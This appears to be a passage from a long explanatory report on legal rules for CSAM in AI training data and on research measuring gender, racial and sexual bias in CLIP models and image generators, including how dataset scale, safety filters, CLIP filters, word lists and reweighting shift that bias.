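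The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026. It creates an offence concerning AI models made to generate child abuse images and lets ministers permit suitable organisations to possess such models for testing. However, only some parts of the Act took effect on 29 June, according to a briefing for police forces by the law firm DWF (2026). In August, the official text still listed the image-generator offence as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. The testing defence protects only the people and purposes that ministers approve, so the Act did not by itself allow every developer to begin testing.

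A developer who downloads billions of pictures and then checks their hashes against those of known abuse images may already possess illegal ones. Thiel told Hendrix that possession laws usually concern people who acted intentionally, and that nobody was sure how they applied to a thousand illegal pictures among almost 6 billion. Checking links against a list before downloading reduces this risk but misses known pictures at new addresses.

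American law bars companies from testing a model with CSAM or trying to make it produce any, even simulated images, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). OpenAI supports a New York bill that would protect companies acting responsibly to detect, classify and report the material.

A U.S. federal bill, the PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act, would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to publish a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and reporting CSAM in training datasets. Developers who followed it would get some protection from civil lawsuits, according to a summary by congress.wiki. The sponsors want developers to screen for known CSAM. This would catch images like those Thiel found, but would not stop a model from combining legal images to produce new CSAM.

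Senator Cornyn, who introduced the bill in July 2025, supported it by citing nearly half a million "AI-related" reports, most of which came from Amazon's faulty matches. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and was still there in June 2026, according to LegiList's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025).

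## Does unfiltered data make a model more biased?

Web datasets still contain captions that describe some groups of people as criminal, sexual or unusual, even after developers remove every illegal image they can find. Models learn from these captions. Researchers can now trace much of a finished model's gender bias to which pictures and words appear together in web data. It is less clear that unfiltered data makes a model more biased than filtered data does, because few researchers have compared the biases of models that differ only in how their training data was filtered.

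### Two kinds of bias

Representation bias means that a group appears in data or outputs more or less often than a stated reference share, so the amount of bias depends on the reference. Suppose women make up 40% of a country's lawyers but only 30% of the lawyers in a training set, and a generator trained on it draws women in 30% of its pictures of lawyers. The generator matches its training data, but it underrepresents women compared with the profession, and by a wider margin compared with the population.

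Association bias means a model links a group with a trait, role or sexual content more strongly than it does other groups. A generator that draws equal numbers of male and female lawyers has no representation bias when measured against a reference of 50%, but it still has an association bias if it draws the men in suits and the women in underwear.

Researchers sometimes say that a model has absorbed a value from its data. This requires only that its outputs follow a judgement nobody asked it to make, not that the model holds opinions. A model treats a group as the normal case if a general word such as "person" mostly produces pictures of that group's members, and it treats a group as sexual if plain requests for its members produce sexualised pictures more often than the same requests for other people.

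*'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion tends to depict a "person" as a light-skinned Western man and that it sexualizes women of color. To measure sexualization, the researchers used a classifier that scores pictures from 0 to 1 for how "sexy" they are. Pictures of a "woman" averaged 0.26, but those of women from Colombia, Venezuela and Peru averaged between 0.6 and 0.8, even though Stable Diffusion's own filter had blocked 17 of the 150 most relevant pictures. American and European women mostly appeared in headshots.

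Leu and colleagues found that explicit-image classifiers wrongly flag women more often than men, but that alone would not explain such a large difference between women of different nationalities. The captions are a more likely explanation, since LAION-400M captions containing "Latina" often also contained sexual terms.

### Measuring bias in an embedding model

CLIP turns pictures and captions into vectors but does not produce either, so researchers look for bias in how close the vectors are. The usual method is an embedding association test, modelled on the tests psychologists use for people's implicit associations. It needs two sets of things to compare, X and Y, and two sets of attributes, A and B. X might be photographs of female scientists and Y photographs of male ones, with sexual phrases as A and scientific job titles as B. For each photograph *w*, the test calculates

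s(w) = average cosine similarity to A − average cosine similarity to B

and then compares the two groups:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s across both

By convention, an effect size *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

For example, two photographs of women might score −0.02 and −0.04, and two of men −0.06 and −0.08. The averages are −0.03 and −0.07, the standard deviation is about 0.026, and *d* is about 1.5, which is very large. But all four scores are negative, so CLIP places every photograph closer to the job titles than to the sexual phrases and would still label all four people as scientists. A large *d* means that the groups' scores differ consistently, but it doesn't mean that the model gets any particular picture wrong.

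Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, ran this test on nine CLIP models, eight from OpenAI and one trained on LAION-400M. They used 20 photographs of women and 20 of men for each of three fields. The photographs of women were significantly closer than those of men to phrases such as "person to kiss" in eight of the nine models for business, seven for medicine and three for science. The largest effect size was 1.20. The researchers had excluded sexually suggestive photographs, so the women's clothing is unlikely to explain the difference.

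They also tested whether CLIP, like people in psychological studies, connects emotions less readily with women who are partly undressed. They used standardised photographs of ten women showing the same emotions in a black shirt and in a black bra. In seven of the nine models, phrases such as "angry person" matched the photographs with the shirt significantly better, with effect sizes of up to 1.37. Five models showed the same pattern for sadness, but most did not for happiness. A program that uses CLIP to help write captions used words for emotions less than half as often when the women wore the bra.

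This is weaker evidence of bias against women, because the photographs include no men. CLIP might also overlook a shirtless man's expression. People who caption a picture of someone in underwear may simply write about the underwear.

### Measuring bias in an image generator

Researchers can test an image generator by requesting the same kind of person many times and counting who appears. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues used three systems to generate portraits of people in 146 professions and compared the results with US employment figures. The people pictured do not exist and have no gender or ethnicity of their own, so the researchers avoided labelling them individually. They first generated 2,040 pictures from prompts that named a gender and ethnicity, and sorted these into 24 groups of similar images. They then matched each portrait from the profession prompts to one of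 these groups and counted how many fell into groups made mostly from prompts with the word "woman".

The table shows the results for three of five bands of professions, arranged by how many of their US workers are women:

| Professions | Women among US workers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth with the fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
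| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fifth with the most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the real share of women in the professions where that share was lowest and highest, but showed too few women in mixed professions. DALL·E 2 showed far too few women in all three groups. The results for race were similar. In the professions with the highest share of Black workers (22.1%), 16.8% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's portraits fell into groups associated with Black people, compared with 4.5% of DALL·E 2's.

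These results do not fit the idea that less filtered data gives a more biased model, since OpenAI had filtered DALL·E 2's training pictures and its filter had removed more pictures of women than of men. But the results cannot show that filtering caused the difference, because OpenAI has not released the data, and Luccioni and colleagues could not tell whether OpenAI was altering prompts before they reached the model.

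The researchers also tested 11 other generators that other developers had built by training Stable Diffusion further. These models differed noticeably in how many women and Black people they showed, so later training can change the biases a model gets from its pre-training data.

Wolfe and colleagues tested two image generators for sexual association by asking for pictures of a girl or boy of a stated age, from 12 to 18, with no sexual wording. A classifier judged up to 73% of one generator's pictures of girls to be sexualised, and up to 42% of Stable Diffusion's. For boys the figure never exceeded 9%. To check whether the classifier was harsher on girls, two researchers labelled 200 of the pictures themselves and judged more of them sexualised than the classifier had.

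Newer generators can show similar patterns along racial lines. In *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025), people rated 1,440 pictures of girls from four generators. Two of them, Meta's and Playground, portrayed Black girls as older and in more revealing clothes than White girls.

None of these studies compares a model trained on raw data with an otherwise identical model trained on filtered data. They show that models trained on web pictures are biased, but not how much of the bias a filter would have prevented.

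### How words and pictures become linked

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 captions containing "nurse", and 900 of them accompany pictures of women. The pictures also share scrubs and hospital corridors. As CLIP learns to match captions with pictures, it will associate "nurse" with all of these features, so it will place a picture of a woman in ordinary clothes slightly closer to "nurse" than a similar picture of a man, even if no caption stated that nurses are women.

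An image generator such as Stable Diffusion learns the same pattern differently. During training, software gradually covers a picture with random noise, and the model learns to remove the noise using the caption as a guide. When the caption includes "nurse", filling in a woman's face is usually the right guess.

An image generator's mistakes can also indicate what was in its training data. According to *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024), Stable Diffusion models cropped 54% of their pictures of nude men at the waist and showed men with female genitals in 12%, but never made the opposite mistake with women. The researchers infer that the training data contained more female nudity than male.

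Until recently, nobody could test this mechanism across a whole dataset, because nobody knew who was in the pictures. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) drew up a list of 374 words for testing CLIP and found some of the same stereotypes in a dataset used to train CLIP models. But they inferred people's gender from the pronouns in captions, and many captions have none.

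*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used software to label nearly 200 million people in the dataset's pictures by perceived gender and race. It labelled about 42% as men and 35% as women, with the rest unclear or mixed. It labelled around 28% as white, four times as many as the next largest group, but could not assign a race for more than half of the people. In a check against human judgements, the software never confused men with women. Its race labels were less reliable, but they agreed with the human ones almost as often as the two human judges agreed with each other.

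The researchers then looked for captions containing any of 63 crime-related words. People whom the software labelled Middle Eastern appeared with these captions about three times as often as their share of the dataset would predict. Black people appeared 51% more often than expected and men 57% more often, while White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often. A caption that mentions a crime may describe the victim or a police officer, so these figures do not measure how often captions call someone a criminal. In either case, CLIP's training links the word with whoever is in the picture.

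Girrbach and colleagues tested whether the dataset's patterns carried over into models, using more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated the share of women in the pictures whose captions contained it, leaving out pictures that showed both men and women. They then measured how strongly CLIP models trained on LAION-400M linked the word with women rather than men, and how often Stable Diffusion generated a picture of a woman when given the word.

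The two sets of figures matched closely. A straight line fitted to the dataset's figures accounted for 57 to 71% of the variation between words in CLIP's gender bias, across three sets of test photographs. For Stable Diffusion it accounted for 63 to 64%, even though that model was trained on parts of a different dataset, LAION-5B, which the researchers expected to have a similar mix.

When this result is summarised as co-occurrence predicting "60–70% of gender bias", the percentage refers to which words lean towards men or women and how far they lean compared with one another. It does not measure how large the bias is, or how much of it would disappear if the data were balanced. A model that doubled every imbalance in its data would fit the line just as well as one that halved them all.

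The researchers also did not train a new model on changed data, so this is a correlation. But a match across so many words is hard to explain another way. Their classifier sometimes guessed gender from clothing, and a CLIP model might do the same, which could strengthen the match a little. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not White. So although the link between crime words and Black or Middle Eastern people is well documented in the data, this study does not show how much of it models pick up.

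### Do models exaggerate the data?

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that image generators appear to exaggerate gender imbalances in their training data mostly because the comparisons use the wrong captions. A generator would appear to do this if, for example, women made up 25% of the engineers in its training data but appeared in only 10% of its pictures of engineers.

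They had Stable Diffusion draw people in 62 occupations, using four short prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" and making 500 pictures for each. They compared these with training pictures whose captions mentioned the same occupation. Their measure was how much further the share of women was from 50% in the generated pictures than in the training pictures:

amplification = |generated share − 50| − |training share − 50|

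For the engineers, this gives |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 15 percentage points. The average across occupations was 12.57 points.

The researchers' prompts never mentioned gender, while 59.5% of the training captions did. In the training data for engineers, women appeared in 40% of the pictures whose captions mentioned gender and 10% of those whose captions did not. Women also made up 10% of the engineers the model generated. When the researchers compared the generated pictures only with captions that left gender out, average amplification fell to 8.66 points. It fell to 4.35 when they also chose the captions most similar to their prompts. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, very little amplification remained.

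People tend to mention what they find unusual, which also helps explain how a model comes to treat one group as normal. In the training data, 68% of the pictures of female mechanics had captions that mentioned the person's gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Suppose 20 of 100 mechanics are women. At those rates, about six of the women and 56 of the men would have captions that leave gender out. Women would then be 20% of all the mechanics but only about 10% of those whose captions just say "mechanic".

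White people seem to be a similar default. Girrbach and colleagues found that the topics most strongly linked with White women in LAION-400M included pregnancy and flowers, which could apply to women anywhere, while those linked with South Asian women included Indian religions and Bollywood.

Seshadri and colleagues' results suggest that the training data, rather than the model, is responsible for most of the bias. They do not show that generators are less biased than people thought, since someone who asks for an engineer still gets a man nine times out of ten. Their method leaves out occupations in which the imbalance changed direction, such as one with mostly women in the data but mostly men in the generated pictures, so the averages do not cover every way a model can depart from its data.

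### Does more data mean more bias?

Abeba Birhane, a critic of the claim that "scale beats noise", worked with Prabhu and colleagues to test whether larger datasets contain proportionally more hateful text. For *Into the LAION's Den*, they ran a hate-speech classifier on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the larger LAION-2B-en. It flagged 0.298% of the LAION-400M captions and 0.344% of the LAION-2B-en captions as hateful, targeted or aggressive.

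The researchers describe this as an increase of nearly 12%. That is a relative figure. In absolute terms, the share rose by less than 0.05 percentage points, from about 30 captions in 10,000 to 34. The 12% figure is also deliberately cautious, because the researchers compared the highest plausible value for the smaller dataset with the lowest plausible value for the larger one. The best estimates differ by 15%.

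The Mozilla Foundation, where Birhane was a fellow, reported in a press release (2023) that the larger dataset had "12% more instances" of hateful content. The number of instances actually rose more than sixfold, from about 1.2 million to about 8 million, mainly because the dataset was more than five times as large.

The share of hateful captions did increase, but the dataset's size may not have caused it. LAION had also lowered its CLIP cutoff for the larger dataset and may have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl, and Birhane and colleagues themselves raise both as possible causes. The classifier also flagged some text that many people would not call hate speech, such as a political headline about spending on "illegal immigrants".

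*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP models with the same design but trained on either LAION-400M or LAION-2B-en. Each model had to choose one of eight labels for each of 597 portraits of people with neutral expressions, all wearing the same grey T-shirt. The labels were "human being", four labels for animals, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table gives the share of men labelled "criminal" by models trained on the smaller dataset, then by those trained on the larger one.

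| Model | Black men | White men | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 (smaller model) | 89%, then 49% | 63%, then 27% | 26, then 23 |
| ViT-B-32 (smaller model) | 99%, then 80% | 89%, then 33% | 10, then 46 |
| ViT-L-14 (larger model) | 12%, then 77% | 8%, then 61% | 4, then 16 |

The rise from 12% to 77% for Black men in the larger model drew the most attention. The paper's abstract describes this as an increase of 65%, but it is an increase of 65 percentage points. In both smaller models, the label became less common with more data.

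For association bias, the gap between groups matters more than the overall rate. The gap between Black and White men grew in two of the three models and hardly changed in the third, which is somewhat stronger evidence that scale increases bias than the mixed results in the first column. The gap jumped in ViT-B-32 partly because the model's first version labelled almost every man a criminal, which left little room for a gap.

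The test is fragile, though, because only one of the eight labels, "human being", is both accurate and harmless. Birhane and colleagues warn that replacing it with a synonym could reverse the results. They also could not control the number of training rounds or how many pairs the models processed at once. The two datasets differ in their CLIP cutoffs as well as in size, so this experiment cannot isolate the effect of size either.

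Studies comparing many models disagree about whether dataset size affects bias. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues tested 43 CLIP models for the human habit of judging character from faces, and found that models trained on larger datasets had biases closer to people's. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tested 131 models and found no significant effect of dataset size. They cite an earlier comparison of nine models in which those trained on larger datasets showed less gender bias. These studies measured different biases, and dataset size may well matter for some and not others.

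### Does it matter where the pictures come from?

*Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (Goyal, Duval and colleagues at Meta, 2022) makes the best case that uncurated data can reduce bias. The researchers trained a very large model on a billion public Instagram pictures, chosen at random from outside the EU. A sample of 10 million included pictures from 192 countries. They report that the model was fairer, less biased and less harmful than models trained with human labels or on collections such as ImageNet.

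This supports the argument that broad collection includes people whom curators leave out. In ImageNet, the largest group of people is males aged 15 to 29, and models trained on it work poorly on pictures from non-Western countries. A random sample of Instagram pictures is not a fair sample of humanity, but it is more varied than ImageNet.

But the model was trained without captions. It learned by comparing altered versions of the same picture and predicting which group of similar pictures they belonged to. It therefore could not learn to link "Latina" with pornography or "criminal" with a Black man's face, the kind of bias CLIP learns from captions. Goyal and colleagues give a reason to collect varied pictures, but not to keep hateful or sexual captions.

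Their comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering. The new model was much larger than most of its rivals and was trained by a different method on far more pictures, which came from a different source. The pictures were also not completely unfiltered, because Instagram's moderators had already had a chance to remove pornography and other material that broke its rules.

### Does filtering reduce bias?

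Of these studies, the one by Ghate and colleagues best separates the influence of data from that of model design. They ran 26 association tests on each of 131 CLIP models, which had 55 designs and were trained on 26 datasets. The tests compared how strongly a model associated pictures of different groups, or words for them, with pleasant and unpleasant things. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The choice of dataset had a significant effect, but the CLIP model's design and number of parameters did not.

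Their baseline was CC12M, a dataset of 12 million image-caption pairs whose makers had replaced people's names with a general word for "person". Compared with models trained on CC12M, effect sizes were on average 0.33 higher for models trained on LAION's data, 0.36 higher for those trained on DataComp's filtered data, and 0.61 higher for those trained on DFN, a collection that a neural network had selected to make models more accurate. The researchers conclude that filters designed to improve accuracy tend to increase bias.

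That conclusion depends heavily on DFN, since the difference between LAION and DataComp is tiny. Combining the tests is also a problem, because they cover not only race, gender and age but also flowers compared with insects, and musical instruments compared with weapons. A model that places flowers closer than insects to pleasant things gets a higher score, although few people would call that a harmful bias. Models trained on better-matched captions may score higher partly because they have learned more overall.

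Similarly, more accurate models had consistently stronger associations for flowers and instruments, but for race the correlation was significant only when the test used pictures alone. When the tests compared pictures of people with pleasant and unpleasant words, the average result for race was the opposite of the usual stereotype.

All these filters select for accuracy. A pornography filter might affect bias differently, by removing many of the image-caption pairs that link women with sex, though it would probably not remove the link completely. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) used the image generator F-Lite because it was reportedly trained only on pictures marked as safe for work, but the model still produced nudity. People also rated pictures from negatively worded prompts as more sexual, regardless of the gender of the person shown. Some explicit training pictures may have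 been mislabelled as safe, or the model may have learned to sexualise people from swimwear and advertising images that the filter correctly allowed.

Other cleaning steps can affect bias too. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, 2024) found cases where removing near-duplicate images, a step meant only to save computing time, widened a model's performance gap between men and women.

To isolate the effect of a filter, researchers would have to train one model on a raw pool and another on the filtered version, with the same design and amount of computing, then give both the same tests for bias. Gadre and colleagues did the first part for DataComp, training models on CommonPool with different filters, but mainly to compare accuracy. Ghate and colleagues included CommonPool models in their tests but treated them as a single family, so their published estimate does not separate the raw pool from its filtered versions.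 Even the raw pool was not fully unfiltered, because Gadre and colleagues had already removed pornography from it.

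## Does filtering create bias of its own?

OpenAI tested its filters by comparing two copies of the image generator GLIDE, one trained on unfiltered pictures and the other on filtered pictures. Most research on bias lacks such a comparison. For the prompt "a ceo", the first copy produced more images of men than of women, and the second produced almost only images of men.

To find out why, OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The filters screened only the images, but the captions gave a rough idea of who was in them. Filtering reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

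On average, filtering hardly changes the balance between women and men. If "woman" and "man" each appeared in 1,000 captions, 860 captions with "woman" and 940 with "man" would remain, so an even split would become roughly 48 to 52.

But the shift can be much larger in particular settings than it is on average. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 women and 200 of the 1,000 men are at the beach. The filter removes 130 of the women's beach pictures and 50 of the men's, plus ten other pictures of each. The total losses are still 14% and 6%, but women's share of the beach pictures falls from 50% to 32%.

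The result for CEOs is harder to explain, because few business portraits are sexual or violent. If women made up 25% of the CEOs before filtering and 5% afterwards, the filter must have kept men's portraits about six times as often as women's. OpenAI did not report how many pictures it generated, so part of the change may be due to chance.

OpenAI suggested two causes for the filters' uneven effect. The web may show women in sexual contexts more often than men, so even an accurate filter would remove more pictures of women. The classifiers may also have flagged harmless pictures of women more often than those of men.

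### Harmless pictures that classifiers flag

Leu and colleagues looked for the second cause in three explicit-image classifiers that other researchers had used. They ran each one on photographs from COCO and from Conceptual Captions, Google's collection of web pictures, showing people whose apparent gender had already been labelled by hand. They treated all the photographs as harmless, so they counted every flag as a mistake.

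| Classifier | Women, web pictures | Men, web pictures | Women, COCO | Men, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

LAION's classifier had by far the largest gap. Filtering the web pictures with it would have reduced women's share of the set from 36% to 32%. The 18.5% figure may be somewhat too high, because a few of the pictures did have a sexual tone. But the classifier also flagged women about six times as often as men in COCO, which mostly shows everyday scenes.

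The researchers covered different parts of each picture to see which ones affected the classifier's score. The score depended mainly on faces, especially women's. In one photograph it depended on a woman's face, although the man beside her was showing much more skin. This is probably because the classifier learned from pornography in which women's faces were common, and so treats a woman's face as a sign of pornography. It flagged few men, and many of those looked feminine or did not conform to gender norms.

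All three classifiers flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people. On the web pictures, LAION's classifier flagged 8.4% of lighter-skinned people and 1.9% of darker-skinned people. There were about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people, so the rates for darker-skinned people are less certain. The rates also varied with age. LAION's classifier flagged 12.3% of people who looked 15 to 29, but only 3.5% of those who looked 30 to 64. Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 9.1% of the children, many of them babies in nappies or without clothes.

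Leu and colleagues did not measure how much pornography the classifiers miss, so their study does not show whether explicit pictures of men get through more often. Errors of this size also cannot explain OpenAI's finding about CEOs. Even at the worst error rates in the table, women's share of the portraits would fall only from 25% to about 21%.

### How reweighting works

OpenAI responded by reweighting its data, making some training pictures count more than others. It explained the method with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If there are 100 of each, a filter that removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs leaves 50 cats and 25 dogs. If each remaining dog then counts twice, the model learns as if there were 50 of each.

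In a real dataset, nobody knows in advance which kinds of picture need more weight. OpenAI therefore took equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and trained a classifier to estimate which dataset a picture came from. It then gave each picture *x* in the filtered dataset the weight

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

The numerator is the estimated probability that the picture came from the unfiltered dataset, and the denominator is the probability that it came from the filtered one. Because the classifier was given equal numbers of pictures from both, the ratio also measures how much more common that kind of picture was before filtering. Multiplying by the ratio restores the original proportions.

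Suppose we give the classifier 600 pictures from each dataset. Dogs make up half of the unfiltered pictures and a third of the filtered ones, which is 300 unfiltered dogs and 200 filtered ones. A dog therefore has a 60% chance of being from the unfiltered dataset, and its weight is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. There are 300 unfiltered cats and 400 filtered ones, which gives a cat a weight of 0.75. A dog now counts twice as much as a cat, so 25 dogs and 50 cats have the same total weight (25 × 1.5 = 50 × 0.75 = 37.5).

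The same calculation gives pictures captioned "woman" about 9% more weight than those captioned "man", based only on OpenAI's overall losses of 14% and 6% respectively.

The classifier must be fairly weak for this to work. Suppose a filter removes 5% of the pictures and a very powerful classifier learns its exact rule. Each remaining picture makes up a slightly larger share of the filtered dataset than of the unfiltered one, by the same factor. The classifier would therefore give every remaining picture a weight of 0.95, and the proportions of cats and dogs would not change. A weaker classifier can recognise a dog but cannot tell which dogs the filter would remove, so it gives all dogs a higher weight. OpenAI used a simple linear classifier on top of a small CLIP model.

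After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values, one above and the other below. Most of the other words OpenAI checked also moved closer to their original frequencies. When OpenAI trained the filtered generator further with the new weights, its pictures for the prompts that had gone wrong became much more like the unfiltered generator's. OpenAI gave no numbers for this improvement, so the evidence that reweighting worked is stronger for the training data than for the model.

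Reweighting also reproduces any bias in the unfiltered data. OpenAI's unfiltered generator already produced more images of male CEOs than female ones, and reweighting aims only to restore that original imbalance.

Reweighting also cannot restore something the filter has removed completely, because no examples remain to give extra weight to. If a filter leaves only two of 1,000 breastfeeding photographs, each would have to count 500 times to restore their original weight. A model might then memorise the two photographs, as image generators sometimes do with repeated pictures.

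The looser, more specific filters for DALL·E 3 were another remedy. OpenAI reports that they reduced the model's bias against generating women, but gives no figures. By default, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who looked White, female and young.

OpenAI describes DALL·E 2's biases as similar, but Luccioni and colleagues found that it drew far too few women in most professions. Both can be true, because a generator can draw many women overall and still draw few female CEOs.

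Looser filters may also cause problems. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes made suggestive images from harmless prompts, such as one about a picnic in a park, and this was most noticeable in images of women. OpenAI does not say whether the looser filters contributed.

### Who passes a CLIP filter

CLIP filters are meant to remove only image-caption pairs in which the caption does not fit the picture. *Who's in and who's out?* tested whether they also remove some groups more than others. The researchers applied DataComp's CLIP filter to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, kept the top-scoring 30%, and compared pass rates, the share of each group's pairs that the filter kept.

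The researchers first searched the captions for words that name identities. Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual" and "transgender" passed the filter much less often than captions naming other groups. Of the captions with "woman" or "women", 61% passed, about twice the rate for all image-caption pairs.

One possible reason is that a photograph seldom shows someone's sexual orientation. CLIP may give "bisexual author at a book fair" a lower score than "author at a book fair" because the extra word matches nothing in the picture. A model trained on the filtered data would then learn from fewer captions about bisexual people, even though the filter would not be singling them out.

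The filter also favoured some stereotypes. Captions containing "career" or "technology" passed more often if they also had a word for men than if they had a word for women. The reverse was true for "queen" and "girl". A CLIP filter can therefore strengthen the link between men and careers even if it keeps equal numbers of men and women.

The researchers ran 100,000 of the pictures through Amazon's face-analysis software, which found exactly one face in about 11,000 of them. Pictures of men outnumbered pictures of women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards, so women's share fell from 41% to 38%.

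The researchers call this exclusion amplification, in which a filter removes a larger share of an already under-represented group and so widens the gap. They repeated the test by comparing the faces with photographs of 597 people who had stated their own gender and race. The difference was slightly smaller, with 28% of men's pictures and 25% of women's passing the filter.

The result varied with age. Among people who looked younger than 20, girls and young women appeared in more pictures than boys and young men, and their pictures passed the filter more often. Among people who looked 20 or older, men appeared in more pictures, and theirs passed more often. A single figure for each gender therefore understates how often the filter removed pictures of women in the older group and of boys and young men in the younger group.

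Race did not follow the pattern of exclusion amplification, in which the filter removes a larger share of groups that are already less common in the data. The software classed about two-thirds of the faces as White, but White faces passed the filter less often than Black or Latino ones. Only Asian faces had a lower pass rate than White faces.

Language affected the pass rate much more than gender did. In a sample of captions, 35.5% were in English, and 48% of those passed. If the overall pass rate was 30%, about 20% of the captions in other languages passed, and English grew to about 57% of the filtered data. This is not surprising, since OpenAI trained CLIP on English text. Among the other languages, Western European ones such as Spanish, Dutch and French had the highest pass rates.

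Websites with country domains outside the West also had lower pass rates. Among English captions alone, the gaps between countries were smaller, and some non-Western regions did well. Language therefore explains much, but not all, of the difference between countries.

These figures depend on software that guesses people's gender and race. Amazon's software sorts everyone into male or female, which leaves out non-binary people, and face detectors make more mistakes with some groups than others. The researchers' own method of inferring race correctly classified 90.6% of test photographs overall but only 65% of photographs of Latina women. They had to drop "white" and "black" from the caption search because those words mostly described clothes.

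The study also does not prove that CLIP treats two otherwise identical pairs differently because of who is in them. Some groups may appear more often on websites with good alt text, so their pictures would pass any filter for matching captions more often. The study leaves out anyone whose pictures DataComp's filters for sexual and toxic material had already removed.

Losses from successive filters multiply. Suppose a developer first applies a filter like OpenAI's, which keeps 86% of women's pictures and 94% of men's, and then a CLIP filter with the gap measured using Amazon's software. An even split would become about 44% women and 56% men, although either filter alone would have left at least 46% women.

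### Word lists and other text filters

A similar problem arose earlier with language models. When Google engineers built C4, a large collection of web text, they removed every page that contained a word from a list of more than 400 "bad" words. According to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, engineers at the picture agency Shutterstock had made the list to clean up search suggestions. Hiding a rude suggestion affects a user very little, but using the list on C4 deleted whole pages.

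Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined the pages removed by Google's list in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic speakers, compared with 6.2% of those in English associated with White speakers. The software that identified the dialects was trained on tweets, so it may have misclassified some web pages, but the differences are very large.

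Even so, C4 contained so little African American English mainly because the dialect was already scarce before filtering. The removal rates imply that its share was only about 0.11% then, and the word list reduced it to 0.07% of the finished collection.

Many of the pages removed by the word list had nothing to do with pornography. When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of them by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Among the removed pages that they read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, including some about same-sex marriage. The rest were offensive or sexual, but a list of words cannot separate the two kinds.

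Later research found that the direction of the bias depends on the type of filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven text filters on web pages and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. The C4 word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A filter that kept pages resembling a collection of popular web links removed more of the mentions of men (44.6%) than of women (33.1%).

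If a developer used both filters and they worked independently, women's share of mentions of Western people would rise from 21% to about 24%. The safety filter's word list is biased against women, but the quality filter removes so much more text that it largely determines the final balance. Auditing only the safety filter could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about who ends up under-represented.

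A developer would want some of the unequal removal. Among Western women, the occupation most often removed was pornographic actor. The quality filters, by contrast, cannot replace a safety filter, because the one based on web links left in 69% of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful.

In a follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested the C4 list on sentences that mention gender. It flagged 61% of sentences about women and 47% of those about men. It also flagged 77% of sentences about transgender people, compared with 49% of those about people who are not transgender. These percentages are high because the researchers counted only sentences that at least one of their four filters had flagged. They show whom the list affects more, but not how much of the web it removes.

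Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters had flagged. For instance, one filter had flagged a sentence about doctors scraping a wart to examine it. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so the filters probably do better on ordinary text. Two students also cannot represent everyone's view of what is harmful.

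All this research concerns text for language models, but a word list applied to captions could remove a photograph captioned "same-sex wedding" as easily as a pornographic one.

### What English-only filtering removes

Developers, including those of CLIP and ALIGN, have often kept only English captions. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, measured the effect with a controlled experiment at Google DeepMind. They trained CLIP-style models on 10 billion image-caption pairs each, using either only English captions or captions from around the world machine-translated into English. The models had the same design and amount of training, and the researchers trained three of each kind to reduce the effect of chance.

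| Test | English only | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Household objects from 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |

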